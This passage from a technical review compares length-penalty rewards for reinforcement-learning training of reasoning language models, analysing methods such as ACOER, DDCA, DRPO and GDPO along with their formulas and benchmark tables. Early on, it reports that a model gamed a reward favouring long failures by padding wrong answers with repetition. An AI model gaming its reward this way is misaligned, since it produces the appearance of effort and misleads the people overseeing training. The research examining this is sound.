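Unlike most researchers who study length, Yeo and colleagues worked with models that were still learning to write long reasoning traces, and they wanted to control how long the traces grew. They trained two models that had already learned to imitate long traces, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Both wrote more and more until they reached the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy then fell because many answers were left unfinished.

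Replacing that reward with the cosine reward made length and accuracy much steadier in Llama-3.1-8B and improved its results on the test benchmarks. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty raised its mean accuracy on four benchmarks from 47.3 to 49.7 per cent. The corresponding run with the plain reward broke down. These runs used Proximal Policy Optimization, which does not compare rollouts within a group, so the full-strength advantages in the table above do not apply to them directly.

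The models also produced longer traces when the reward for a right answer was small compared with the penalty for a wrong one, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as a kind of risk aversion. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.2, answering has a positive expected reward once the chance of being right passes 17 per cent. If a wrong answer earns −1, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, which gives the model an incentive to reason longer before answering.

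With enough training, however, the model began padding its traces on hard questions with repetition, which was an easier way to make wrong answers long. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers had counted as a sign of trying another approach. The lower the training accuracy, the more strongly the reward favoured length and the more the model repeated itself. The researchers added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, which improved accuracy and shortened the traces. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens and not to the whole answer.

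So rewarding longer failures produced longer text, but not necessarily more search. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model trained with the cosine reward, also reports that outputs gradually lengthened and takes this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. But Yeo and colleagues found padding, so length alone can't support that conclusion. If a model already writes too much, the reversed rule also encourages even longer output on the problems where it wastes the most text.

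### Varying the penalty on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* has the most direct test of how wrong answers should be treated. The researchers gave right answers the same bonus for brevity throughout and varied only β, the weight of a length term on wrong answers:

r = c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/L) − β·(1 − c)·(1 − ℓ/L)

The rest of the set-up, including the format bonus, matched the uniform-penalty run. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, with mean tokens in brackets. Before training, the model scored 88.8 per cent with a mean of 5,553 tokens.

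| Step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 88.0 (3,366) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0 (3,937) | 80.6 (1,634) | 76.0 (1,598) | 83.8 (1,823) | 87.6 (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
| 1,000 | 87.8 (2,571) | 55.8 (984) | 62.4 (881) | 56.0 (594) | 67.8 (1,392) |
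| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of β = 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on right answers. One of the two runs that applied the length term only to right answers also collapsed. The researchers conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, and that removing it is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

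Their explanation is that, in groups with both right and wrong answers, a penalty on long wrong answers pushes the model steadily towards shorter reasoning. In groups where every answer is wrong, they argue, the supposed divergence of the advantages drives the model towards no reasoning at all.

Neither part fits the experiment as the study describes it. The analysis assumes that a wrong answer earns −βℓ, so longer failures score lower, but under the printed formula they score higher. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens loses 0.75β and one of 6,000 loses 0.25β. If the code followed the formula, these three runs tested a reversed penalty, and the length term favoured longer wrong answers even as the model's answers got shorter. If the code had the opposite sign, the study misprints the formula in several places, including its list of exact rewards.

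The divergence argument fails in any case, because normalisation keeps the advantage at 1 in the two-rollout proof. The proof wrongly holds the difference between the two lengths fixed while their standard deviation shrinks to zero.

The study's wider comparison doesn't support the explanation either. The researchers count collapses in eight out of eight cases among methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers, and in one out of six among correct-only methods and methods with a fixed threshold. Yet GRPO-LEAD, one of the collapsed methods, is a correct-only penalty by its printed formula, because it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It ended at 55.8 per cent on MATH-500. ReCut, another collapsed method, gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, so the shortest wrong answers get the lowest reward. Among the collapsed runs whose formulas the study prints, only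 the uniform penalty gives longer wrong answers a lower reward. One of the stable methods has no length term.

The five β runs are also too few to show whether β affects collapse just by counting which runs collapsed. If β made no difference and four of the five were going to collapse anyway, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the survivor was one of the two runs with β = 0.

The table also shows that the runs with shorter answers at step 400 broke down sooner. The two with the shortest answers at that point, β = 0 (run 2) and β = 0.01, had lost accuracy by step 600. The run with β = 0.05 followed by step 800 and the run with β = 0.10 by step 1,000. The run that did not break down had the longest answers throughout. Accuracy at a given length was similar whatever the value of β. At about 1,800 tokens, for example, the runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0.10 scored 83.8 and 82.8 per cent. The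 runs differed in how fast their answers shortened, and a larger β went with slower shortening. A reversed penalty should have this effect, but with one run at each value, the pattern could be chance.

The run that seemed to survive may only have been collapsing more slowly. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.8 to 84.4 per cent between steps 1,000 and 1,200. On OlympiadBench it still used 4,767 tokens per answer, but its accuracy fell from 55.3 per cent before training to 33.2 per cent at the end. The uniform-penalty run, which had plainly collapsed, scored 32.5 per cent on the same benchmark.

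A correct-only penalty can fail in this way because it removes only half of the normalisation problem. When all 16 answers are right, the weight of 0.3 still cancels. A model that solves nearly nine in ten MATH-500 problems will produce many such groups on training problems of similar difficulty. The researchers also attribute the correct-only collapse to over-compression of right answers.

They also found that the share of groups with no variation in reward was a useful warning sign of collapse. It was above 50 per cent about 200 steps before accuracy fell in the runs that collapsed, and stayed below 35 per cent in stable runs.

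### ACOER's three controls

The study's own method, Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), tries to keep the pressure on right answers from running away. A right answer earns

r = 1 + αₜ·g(ℓ/Bₜ), with g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

and a wrong answer earns nothing for length. The bonus has two moving parts, the budget Bₜ and the weight αₜ.

The budget replaces the fixed limit L. It is 85 per cent of the running average length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. If right answers currently average 4,000 tokens, the budget is 3,400, and g is about 0.62 for rollout A, which has 2,000 tokens. As printed, g is undefined for a right answer more than 2 per cent longer than the average, because the logarithm's argument is zero or negative. An implementation therefore has to set a minimum for g, and if that minimum is zero, rollout B gets no bonus.

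The weight αₜ starts at 0.02 and must stay between 0.01 and 0.5. It rises by 2 per cent per step as long as accuracy holds up, and falls by 5 per cent per step when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps. It needs 137 increases to reach 0.3, the weight that the other runs used from the beginning.

With the linear bonus, each token saved is worth 0.3/L, however short the answer, so the researchers' argument that a fixed limit gives ever larger bonuses for small savings as answers shorten does not hold. Shrinking the budget actually makes each saved token worth more. The curve of g may restrain the model, because it flattens for answers well below the budget, so going from short to very short adds little reward. Lowering the adjustable weight αₜ eases the pressure only in mixed groups, because αₜ cancels, just as λ does, when every answer in a group is right.

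Whatever the mechanism, the one reported run did well:

| Benchmark | Before training | ACOER, step 1,200 | No length term, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.4 (2,134) | 88.8 (4,091) |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 (7,958) | 78.1 (3,509) | 77.6 (6,277) |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3 (9,579) | 55.3 (5,177) | 56.2 (7,982) |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 (13,298) | 36.7 (8,922) | 33.3 (11,836) |

On MATH-500, ordinary training without a length term cut tokens by 26 per cent, so not all of ACOER's 62 per cent reduction comes from its reward. But ACOER scored four points higher than the surviving correct-only run while using slightly fewer tokens, and on OlympiadBench it scored 22 points higher.

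ACOER also shortened responses proportionally more on easier problems. On level 1 of MATH-500, the easiest of five levels, mean length fell by 79 per cent, from 2,814 to 603 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 97.7 per cent. On level 5, the hardest, length fell by 53 per cent, from 8,404 to 3,986 tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. This loss may not be real, because it amounts to five problems out of 134, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 hard problems. If it is real, it matters because the hardest problems most need long reasoning.

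A larger doubt is that a single surviving run of ACOER is not strong evidence that its controls prevent collapse, since the plain correct-only penalty also survived one run out of two by the study's criterion. Each run took about 48 hours of GPU time, which limited how many the researchers could repeat, and they tested only a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### Penalties on wrong answers that did not collapse

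ERR+ applies a length signal to wrong answers and did not collapse, so such a signal doesn't always lead to collapse. Its training has two phases. In the first, right answers earn a bonus for drops in entropy, which occur when the model goes from being uncertain about its next token to fairly certain. Jiang and colleagues add up these drops and divide by the logarithm of the trace's length, so that a model can't earn much just by writing more. The one-sided length penalty applies only in the second phase.

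They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the length phase alone, which is the cleaner test of the rule. The figures are means over five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 6,818 |
| GRPO without a length term | 64.2 | 7,240 |
| One-sided length penalty only | 62.9 | 5,465 |
| Entropy and length rewards together | 62.6 | 6,459 |
| Entropy first, then length (full ERR+) | 68.4 | 5,450 |

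The one-sided penalty cut token use by a fifth and left accuracy unchanged, whereas ordinary training raised accuracy slightly. The last row shows the best of four runs. Mean accuracy across all four was 66.1 per cent, with a mean of 5,794 tokens.

This does not prove that the rule is safe, for two reasons. Jiang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose answer length was not an outlier. That is a sensible way to pick a model, but it would also discard the later part of a run that had collapsed. They also trained on GSM8K, whose problems this model gets right about 85 per cent of the time. Groups in which all eight rollouts are wrong, where a one-sided penalty does the most damage, were therefore probably rare.

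Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, compared the two choices in a single ablation on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), shows the model what shorter reasoning looks like. For each problem it samples three full answers, cuts each one after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length, and makes the model answer from there. Of the 12 rollouts in a group, nine are therefore short. The length reward normally goes only to right answers. In the ablation it went to wrong ones as well:

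| Length reward | Mean accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9 | 3,617 | 11,046 |
| Right answers only | 63.3 | 2,072 | 6,641 |
| All answers | 60.2 | 3,823 | 9,711 |

The correct-only version was better on both counts. The other version failed by producing long answers, not the very short ones seen in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. Han and colleagues blame conflicting signals, since a short wrong answer and a long right one can earn similar rewards. With their weights, the wrong answer could even earn more. The shortest rollout earns a length reward of 1.19 and the longest 0.05. If the formula carried over unchanged, the shortest answer would earn 1.29 when wrong but properly formatted, and the longest would earn only 1.05 when right.

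That incentive should shorten answers, so it does not explain the result by itself. Training lasted only 100 steps, and most of the collapses described so far became visible later than that. The method also responds irregularly to its settings. With a length weight of 1.5 and an accuracy weight of 1.0, answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,553 tokens, more than the 2,997 with no length reward. The ablation supports leaving wrong answers out of a large length reward, but it does not test whether a small penalty for long wrong answers causes collapse.

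### Starting the penalty later

*Kimi k1.5* trained first without any length term, then added its one-sided penalty. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead applied the Kimi-style reward from the first step when training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. Answers quickly became very short, the variety of approaches shrank and accuracy became unstable.

Their alternative is a lazy length penalty, which applies only under three conditions:

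- The answer is right. Wrong answers get no length term, and the shortest and longest lengths come from right answers only.
- The answer is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest right one. In the puzzle experiments this margin was 200 tokens, and every right answer within it earned the same bonus of 0.5.
- Accuracy on the current batch is within five points of its best so far. Otherwise the length term is switched off for the whole batch.

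In the four-rollout example with the penalty switched on, A receives a reward of 1.5, B receives 0.5, and the two wrong answers, C and D, receive 0. The advantages are +1.63 for A, 0 for B and −0.82 for C and D. B is correct, but its zero advantage means that training does not reinforce it. A length rule that applies only to correct answers, with a full weight of 1, can therefore still suppress a long but successful search.

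The accuracy condition is less strict than the word "lazy" suggests, because the penalty is already on for the first batch, when current accuracy is also the best so far. Early in training, accuracy varied enough to keep the penalty off much of the time, and the penalty came on more regularly as results became steadier.

The method worked well on the puzzles, which involve two to eight people. The training column averages answer length over the whole run, as a measure of what training cost:

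| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens during training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 79 | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi-style penalty in a later stage | 82 | 1,477 | 763 |
| Lazy penalty | 93 | 889 | 535 |

Yuan and colleagues added the conditions one at a time. Limiting the penalty to right answers was enough to prevent the most severe shortening, and the margin and the accuracy condition each made training steadier. Training without a margin produced the shortest answers but reduced accuracy. Leaving the penalty on almost all the time also shortened answers further and reduced accuracy.

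The Kimi-style results reflect timing as much as the treatment of wrong answers. The one-sided rule wrecked training when applied from the start but did no harm once the model had learned the task. In mathematics it did about as well as the lazy penalty. In one of three training set-ups, DeepScaleR, the later Kimi-style stage reached a mean of 46.8 per cent with 1,678 tokens, and the lazy penalty reached 48.0 per cent with 1,700. In another, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the Kimi-style stage was slightly ahead, with 43.3 per cent against 42.9 and fewer tokens. The clear advantage of the lazy penalty there was that training took less compute, because it shortened answers during the main run.

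The ERR+ results also suggest that it matters when the length reward is introduced. Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the model updates from their entropy and length rewards, where −1 means the updates are directly opposed. On GSM8K, it rose from −0.45 before training to −0.05 after the entropy phase. They attribute the early conflict to length pressure removing uncertain, exploratory passages before the model has learned to resolve them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, likewise describes collapse under length penalties as often occurring early in training.

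Starting the length penalty late does not protect a model indefinitely. All the runs that collapsed in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* began with a capable reasoning model. The lazy penalty's accuracy condition would switch the length term off if accuracy fell like this, but it depends on a checker that grades answers correctly. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the penalty shortens those too, and measured accuracy does not reveal the problem.

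## Comparing length only among correct answers

Wrong answers can affect a length penalty even when the penalty applies only to correct ones. If length and correctness are combined into one score, GRPO compares each correct answer's score with the mean for the whole group, which includes the wrong answers. Several methods avoid this by comparing a correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem.

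### The diluted baseline

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse the problem and propose a method called Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). They start from a correct-only penalty in which a right answer of ℓ tokens earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0, so γ is the price of a token. If ρ is the group's solve rate and L̄ is the average length of its right answers, the group's mean reward is

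mean(r) = ρ(1 − γL̄)

Subtracting this from the reward of a right answer gives

r − mean(r) = (1 − ρ) − γ(ℓ − ρL̄)

The first term, 1 − ρ, is what the answer would get without a length penalty. The second term penalises length, but it compares ℓ with ρL̄ rather than L̄. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, at 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. Correct answers average 8,000 tokens and the solve rate is 0.25, so the comparison length is only 2,000 tokens. The 6,000-token answer is shorter than the average correct answer but is still penalised for 4,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline and argue that it over-penalises correct answers, especially on hard problems.

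The algebra is correct, but a low baseline alone can't cause this problem. GRPO subtracts the same number from every reward in the group, which doesn't change the ranking of the correct answers or the gaps between them. The table shows the example at γ = 0.00005, before any division by the standard deviation. In the last column, the penalty for each correct answer is based on its difference from 8,000 tokens.

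| Rollout | No length penalty | Shared score | Length centred among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 6,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.55 | +0.85 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.35 | +0.65 |
| Each of six wrong answers | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Both penalties put the two right answers 0.20 apart, but the shared score reduces the average gap between right and wrong answers from 1.00 to 0.60, because an average right answer earns only 1 − γL̄. That expression does not include the solve rate, so hard problems lose more of the reward for being right because their right answers are longer, not because more wrong answers pull down the mean.

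A length score that sums to zero among the correct answers leaves their average reward at 1. It also avoids penalising a lone correct answer, because there is no other correct answer to compare its length with. Under the shared score, a lone correct answer of 10,000 tokens would earn only 0.5.

After dividing by the standard deviation, the shared score's advantages become +2.08, +1.32 and −0.57, and the centred score's become +1.95, +1.49 and −0.57. The division almost completely restores the gap between right and wrong answers, so the problem now appears in the gap between the two right answers, which is 0.76 under the shared score and 0.46 under the centred one. Division magnifies advantages in groups whose rewards vary little, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes. With or without it, the shared score gives length more weight relative to correctness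 than the centred score does.

Comparing length only among right answers is not enough if the length score doesn't average zero, as Arora and Zanette's penalty shows. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives Arora and Zanette's reward for a right answer as 1 − α·sigmoid(z), where z is how many standard deviations the answer's length is above the mean for right answers. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. It averages about a half here, so right answers lose an average of about α/2 of their reward on every problem, easy or hard.

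A centred score does not require separate advantages either. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a multiple of z itself within a single reward. Since z sums to zero among correct answers, their average reward stays at 1.

### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

A shared score can also make the update discourage a correct answer. In an example from *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three of six rollouts are correct, and these are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. Arora and Zanette's formula gives them rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The advantage of the longest falls from +1 without a length penalty to −0.17 with it. These rewards correspond to α = 1, a very strong penalty. At α = 0.2, one of the values Li and colleagues used in their experiments, the same answer would have an advantage of about +0.86.

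This reversal is most likely on easy problems. In the eight-rollout example, where two answers are right and average 8,000 tokens, a right answer's advantage turns negative only above 17,000 tokens. If seven were right at the same average length, it would turn negative above 9,500. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) similarly notes that when 15 of 16 answers are right, those of above-average length may inevitably get negative advantages.

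When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages sum to zero, so any preference for shorter answers must give some correct answers a negative advantage. This may do no harm on an easy problem, since the model already has shorter correct answers and the penalty is meant to favour them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, rule out negative advantages for right answers, and their formula shows the cost. Their length score s is zero for wrong answers and for right answers up to a target length, and becomes more negative as a right answer exceeds the target. They set the weight on s to the largest value that keeps every right answer's advantage at zero or above:

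weight = (share of wrong answers) / (mean(s) − min(s))

If every answer in a group is right, the weight is zero, so the method does not push the model to shorten its answers on the problems where waste is easiest to cut. If a group has both right and wrong answers, and a right answer is longer than the target, the longest right answer gets an advantage of zero. The update therefore neither discourages nor reinforces that long successful search.

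### How DDCA separates length from correctness

DDCA computes one advantage for correctness and another for length, then combines them. Both use a leave-one-out comparison, which subtracts the average score of the other rollouts. These are the steps for the two right answers of 6,000 and 10,000 tokens in a group of eight:

1. Score each rollout 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and subtract the average of the other seven. Each right answer gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.857, and each wrong one gets −2/7 = −0.286.
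2. Standardise length among the right answers only. Their mean is 8,000 tokens and their standard deviation is 2,000, so the values of z are −1 and +1.
3. Apply the sigmoid, which gives 0.269 and 0.731. This limits the effect of an extremely long answer.
4. Subtract the average of the other right answers, which leaves −0.462 and +0.462.
5. Multiply by the solve rate, 2/8, to ease the length pressure on hard problems. The length advantages are −0.116 and +0.116, and wrong answers get 0.
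6. Multiply the length advantage by a weight β and subtract it from the correctness advantage. At β = 0.2, the totals are +0.880 for the shorter right answer, +0.834 for the longer one and −0.286 for each wrong answer.

The length advantages sum to zero, so they don't change the average reward for a correct answer. If there is only one correct answer, steps 2 and 4 both divide by zero, so an implementation has to set the length term to zero.

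Standardising removes the size of the differences in length, as it does in GRPO, so the pressure to shorten answers does not weaken as their lengths become more similar. When every answer is correct, β still controls the strength of this pressure, unlike in GRPO, because DDCA does not divide the combined score by a standard deviation.

### DDCA's results

Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on 2,470 AIME and AMC problems. Other developers had made the second model from the first by further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with mean tokens in brackets.

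| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilled model**, before training | 81.2 (1,683) | 85.0 (4,662) | 71.8 (7,945) | 21.9 (12,158) |
| Leave-one-out, no length term | 85.1 (1,921) | 86.1 (4,166) | 76.1 (6,953) | 25.0 (11,202) |
| GRPO with a plain length penalty | 76.1 (421) | 84.3 (3,069) | 74.5 (5,336) | 23.3 (10,160) |
| DDCA | 85.0 (1,211) | 86.2 (3,248) | 76.3 (5,556) | 26.5 (9,616) |
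| **DeepScaleR**, before training | 86.9 (1,700) | 90.1 (3,093) | 81.7 (4,993) | 31.1 (8,301) |
| Leave-one-out, no length term | 87.2 (1,424) | 89.5 (2,843) | 82.3 (4,468) | 30.8 (7,994) |
| GRPO with a plain length penalty | 77.2 (224) | 89.1 (2,036) | 79.4 (3,226) | 27.5 (6,437) |
| DDCA | 86.9 (672) | 88.8 (2,082) | 83.2 (3,515) | 29.8 (6,109) |

On the distilled model, DDCA matched or slightly beat training without a length term while using about a fifth fewer tokens on average. On DeepScaleR, it used about a third fewer tokens on average than the starting model, while average accuracy fell from 72.5 to 72.2 per cent. On GSM8K, DDCA reduced token use by 60 per cent with DeepScaleR and 28 per cent with the distilled model.

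The gains on AIME 2025 are less certain. DDCA raised the distilled model's score by 4.6 points, but training without a length term raised it by 3.1. On DeepScaleR, DDCA scored 29.8 per cent, below the starting model's 31.1. The extra 1.5 points on the distilled model and the 1.3-point loss on DeepScaleR each amount to less than half a problem out of 30. Peng and colleagues also tried β at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 24.9 to 23.1 per cent as β rose. The 26.5 in the main results lies outside that range, which is another reason to doubt that a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

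The plain penalty's results do not fit the dilution argument well. If dilution were the main problem, accuracy should fall most on hard problems. Yet on the distilled model, the plain penalty lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on GSM8K and raised it by 1.4 on AIME 2025. On DeepScaleR, it lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on AIME 2025. The 224-token answers on GSM8K look more like the over-compression that GRPO can cause when every answer in a group is right and its normalisation cancels the penalty's weight. DDCA used leave-one-out comparisons without GRPO's normalisation, so part of its advantage over the plain penalty may come from using a different algorithm.

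Peng and colleagues cite MATH-500 results by difficulty as evidence of dilution. DDCA scored 71.8 per cent on the hardest problems, against 70.6 for a competing length penalty, while the two scored nearly the same on the easiest. But the 1.2-point gap on the hardest problems amounts to fewer than two of the 134 at that level.

Their ablation on the distilled model is more informative, because it removes one part of DDCA at a time:

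| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 86.2 (3,248) | 26.5 (9,616) |
| Separate advantages, no scaling by solve rate | 86.3 (3,044) | 21.9 (8,992) |
| Scaling by solve rate, length compared across all rollouts | 86.5 (3,973) | 25.4 (11,111) |

Without scaling by solve rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell back to the untrained model's level. Comparing length across all rollouts lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by about one point and used more tokens on both benchmarks. In this test, comparing length only among correct answers mainly saved tokens, and scaling by solve rate did more to protect accuracy on hard problems.

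Peng and colleagues attribute the longer answers to dilution weakening the length signal, although according to their derivation, dilution exaggerates the penalty. A simpler explanation may be the leave-one-out step, which doubles the gap in length scores when only two correct answers are compared but widens it by only a seventh when all eight rollouts are. Comparing correct answers separately would therefore also have strengthened the pressure to be brief.

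### DRPO's weights

Li and colleagues reach the same separation without advantages. Their method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), builds on an algorithm called DisCO, which directly raises the likelihood of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Each answer's score, s, is the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. DRPO maximises

Σ wᵢsᵢ − τ·log Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

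The first sum covers the right answers and the second the wrong ones. The second term pushes down most on the wrong answers that the model finds most likely, and the constant τ sets how strongly it concentrates on them. A separate constraint limits how far the model can move in one update. Length enters only through the weights on right answers:

wᵢ = exp((1 − ℓᵢ/L)/λ) / Σₖ exp((1 − ℓₖ/L)/λ)

The sum in the denominator runs over right answers only, so the weights are always positive and add up to 1. A lone right answer gets a weight of 1 at any length. Here a smaller λ means a stronger preference for short answers. For rollouts A and B from the four-rollout example, with 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,000, the weights are:

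| λ | A: 2,000 tokens | B: 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

DRPO never turns B into a negative example, but at λ = 0.1 the model barely learns from B. If B used a more reliable approach and A was a lucky guess, the update would mostly reinforce the guess.

Li and colleagues trained three distilled models with DRPO for 1,000 steps and compared each with the same model trained with DisCO, which has no length term. On GSM8K at λ = 0.1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were 77 per cent shorter (356 tokens against 1,563) and its accuracy was 1.1 per cent lower in relative terms. The closest competing method shortened answers by 68 per cent and reduced accuracy by 4.3 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 969 tokens to 261, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 per cent. On logic puzzles, DRPO cut tokens by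 a third, from 2,095 to 1,400, with no loss of accuracy.

Accuracy again fell more on hard problems. Li and colleagues score efficiency as the relative cut in tokens minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. At λ = 0.1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored −0.73 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and the 7-billion one scored −0.46, while both scored about +0.67 on GSM8K. If the smaller model saved any tokens on AIME, its score means it lost more than 7 per cent of its accuracy there. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama scored just above zero, at +0.04. Li and colleagues suggest adapting λ to difficulty, which DRPO does not do.

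DRPO showed a smaller advantage in an independent comparison. Nohara and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with DRPO, Arora and Zanette's penalty, and a third method that scales its penalty by solve rate, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. They varied the strength of each method and plotted accuracy against length. All three gave similar curves, with accuracy rising to a peak at an intermediate length and then levelling off or falling.

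They also found DRPO unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model that had not yet learned to write long reasoning traces. They attribute the instability to DisCO's averaging over tokens, which has the same effect as the division by length in the original GRPO loss. At the start of training, answer lengths within a problem had a standard deviation of 1.10 times the mean on this model, compared with 0.45 on the distilled one. Wrong answers also grew much longer than right ones, which suggests that the method did too little to suppress long wrong answers.

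### GDPO's separate normalisation

Chen and colleagues separate the two signals another way, by normalising each across the whole group before adding them. They report that their full method did not work acceptably without this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to any number of rewards, then normalises the total across the training batch so that its scale doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

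The GDPO paper argues that GRPO loses information about how many rewards a rollout earned. Suppose one of two rollouts earns no reward and the other earns either one or two. By the paper's calculation, GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of +0.71 in both cases, while GDPO gives it +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for two.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers does not restrict the length comparison to them. Suppose a rollout earns a length reward of 1 if it is correct and uses at most 4,000 tokens. In the four-rollout example, only A earns it, so A's length advantage is +1.73. B is correct but too long, and it gets the same −0.58 as the wrong answers, C and D. Adding the correctness advantages gives +2.73 for A, +0.42 for B and −1.58 for C and D, before the batch step. B's total is positive here because its correctness advantage outweighs its negative length advantage, but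 the method does not guarantee this.

Liu and colleagues tested both choices, how to normalise and which answers can earn the length reward, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Who can earn the length reward | Normalisation | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Answers over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| All answers | shared (GRPO) | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| All answers | separate (GDPO) | 53.1 | 0.2 |
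| Right answers only | shared (GRPO) | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Right answers only | separate (GDPO) | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Separate normalisation gave higher accuracy and fewer long answers under either reward. Restricting the reward to correct answers also raised accuracy, but more answers ran over the limit, so some of that gain may come from the extra tokens. The best and worst trained versions differ by 7.5 points, a little over two problems.

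In another of their tests, dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, did not work well enough as a substitute. They trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for using the required format. Over five runs, the model never learned the format without the division, but it reached 76 per cent correct formatting with GRPO and 81 per cent with GDPO.

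Restricting the length reward to correct answers also made its weight easier to tune. When all answers could earn the reward, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

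## Setting the penalty by how often a problem is solved

In the DDCA ablation, scaling the length penalty by the solve rate did more to protect accuracy on hard problems than comparing length only among correct answers. Several other methods rely mainly on such scaling, penalising length heavily on problems the model nearly always solves and lightly or not at all on problems it rarely solves.

### The case for cheaper tokens on hard problems

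Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, treat the question as one of price. If a model spends n tokens on a problem q and each token costs λ, the value of the attempt is

U(n) = Pr(correct | q, n) − λn

The model should continue until another token adds less than λ to the chance of a right answer. That chance levels off early on an easy problem but may keep rising for thousands of tokens on a hard one.

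This shows that the model should use more tokens on hard problems, but not that the penalty per token should be lower there. With the same penalty per token on every problem, the best stopping point already comes later on hard ones. The argument for a lower penalty has to rest on how training works. GRPO updates the model from a few noisy rollouts rather than finding the best stopping point for each problem, and its normalisation gives length the most weight on problems where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

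*PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a uniform penalty in which accuracy stayed high on the MATH-500 problems that the model solved more than 75 per cent of the time but dropped sharply on the rest.

The token-penalty argument also assumes that extra tokens help at least as much on a harder problem as on an easier one, however many the model has already used. CODA's algorithm does not depend on this assumption, but the argument for using more tokens on the very hardest problems does.

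### Two penalties that follow the solve rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which multiplies the price of a token by the solve rate. For a group of n rollouts with solve rate ρ, the reward is

r = c − β·ℓ·max(ρ, 1/n)

Here c and ℓ are defined as before, and the main runs used β = 10⁻⁷. The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers, and the floor of 1/n keeps the penalty above zero even when every rollout fails.

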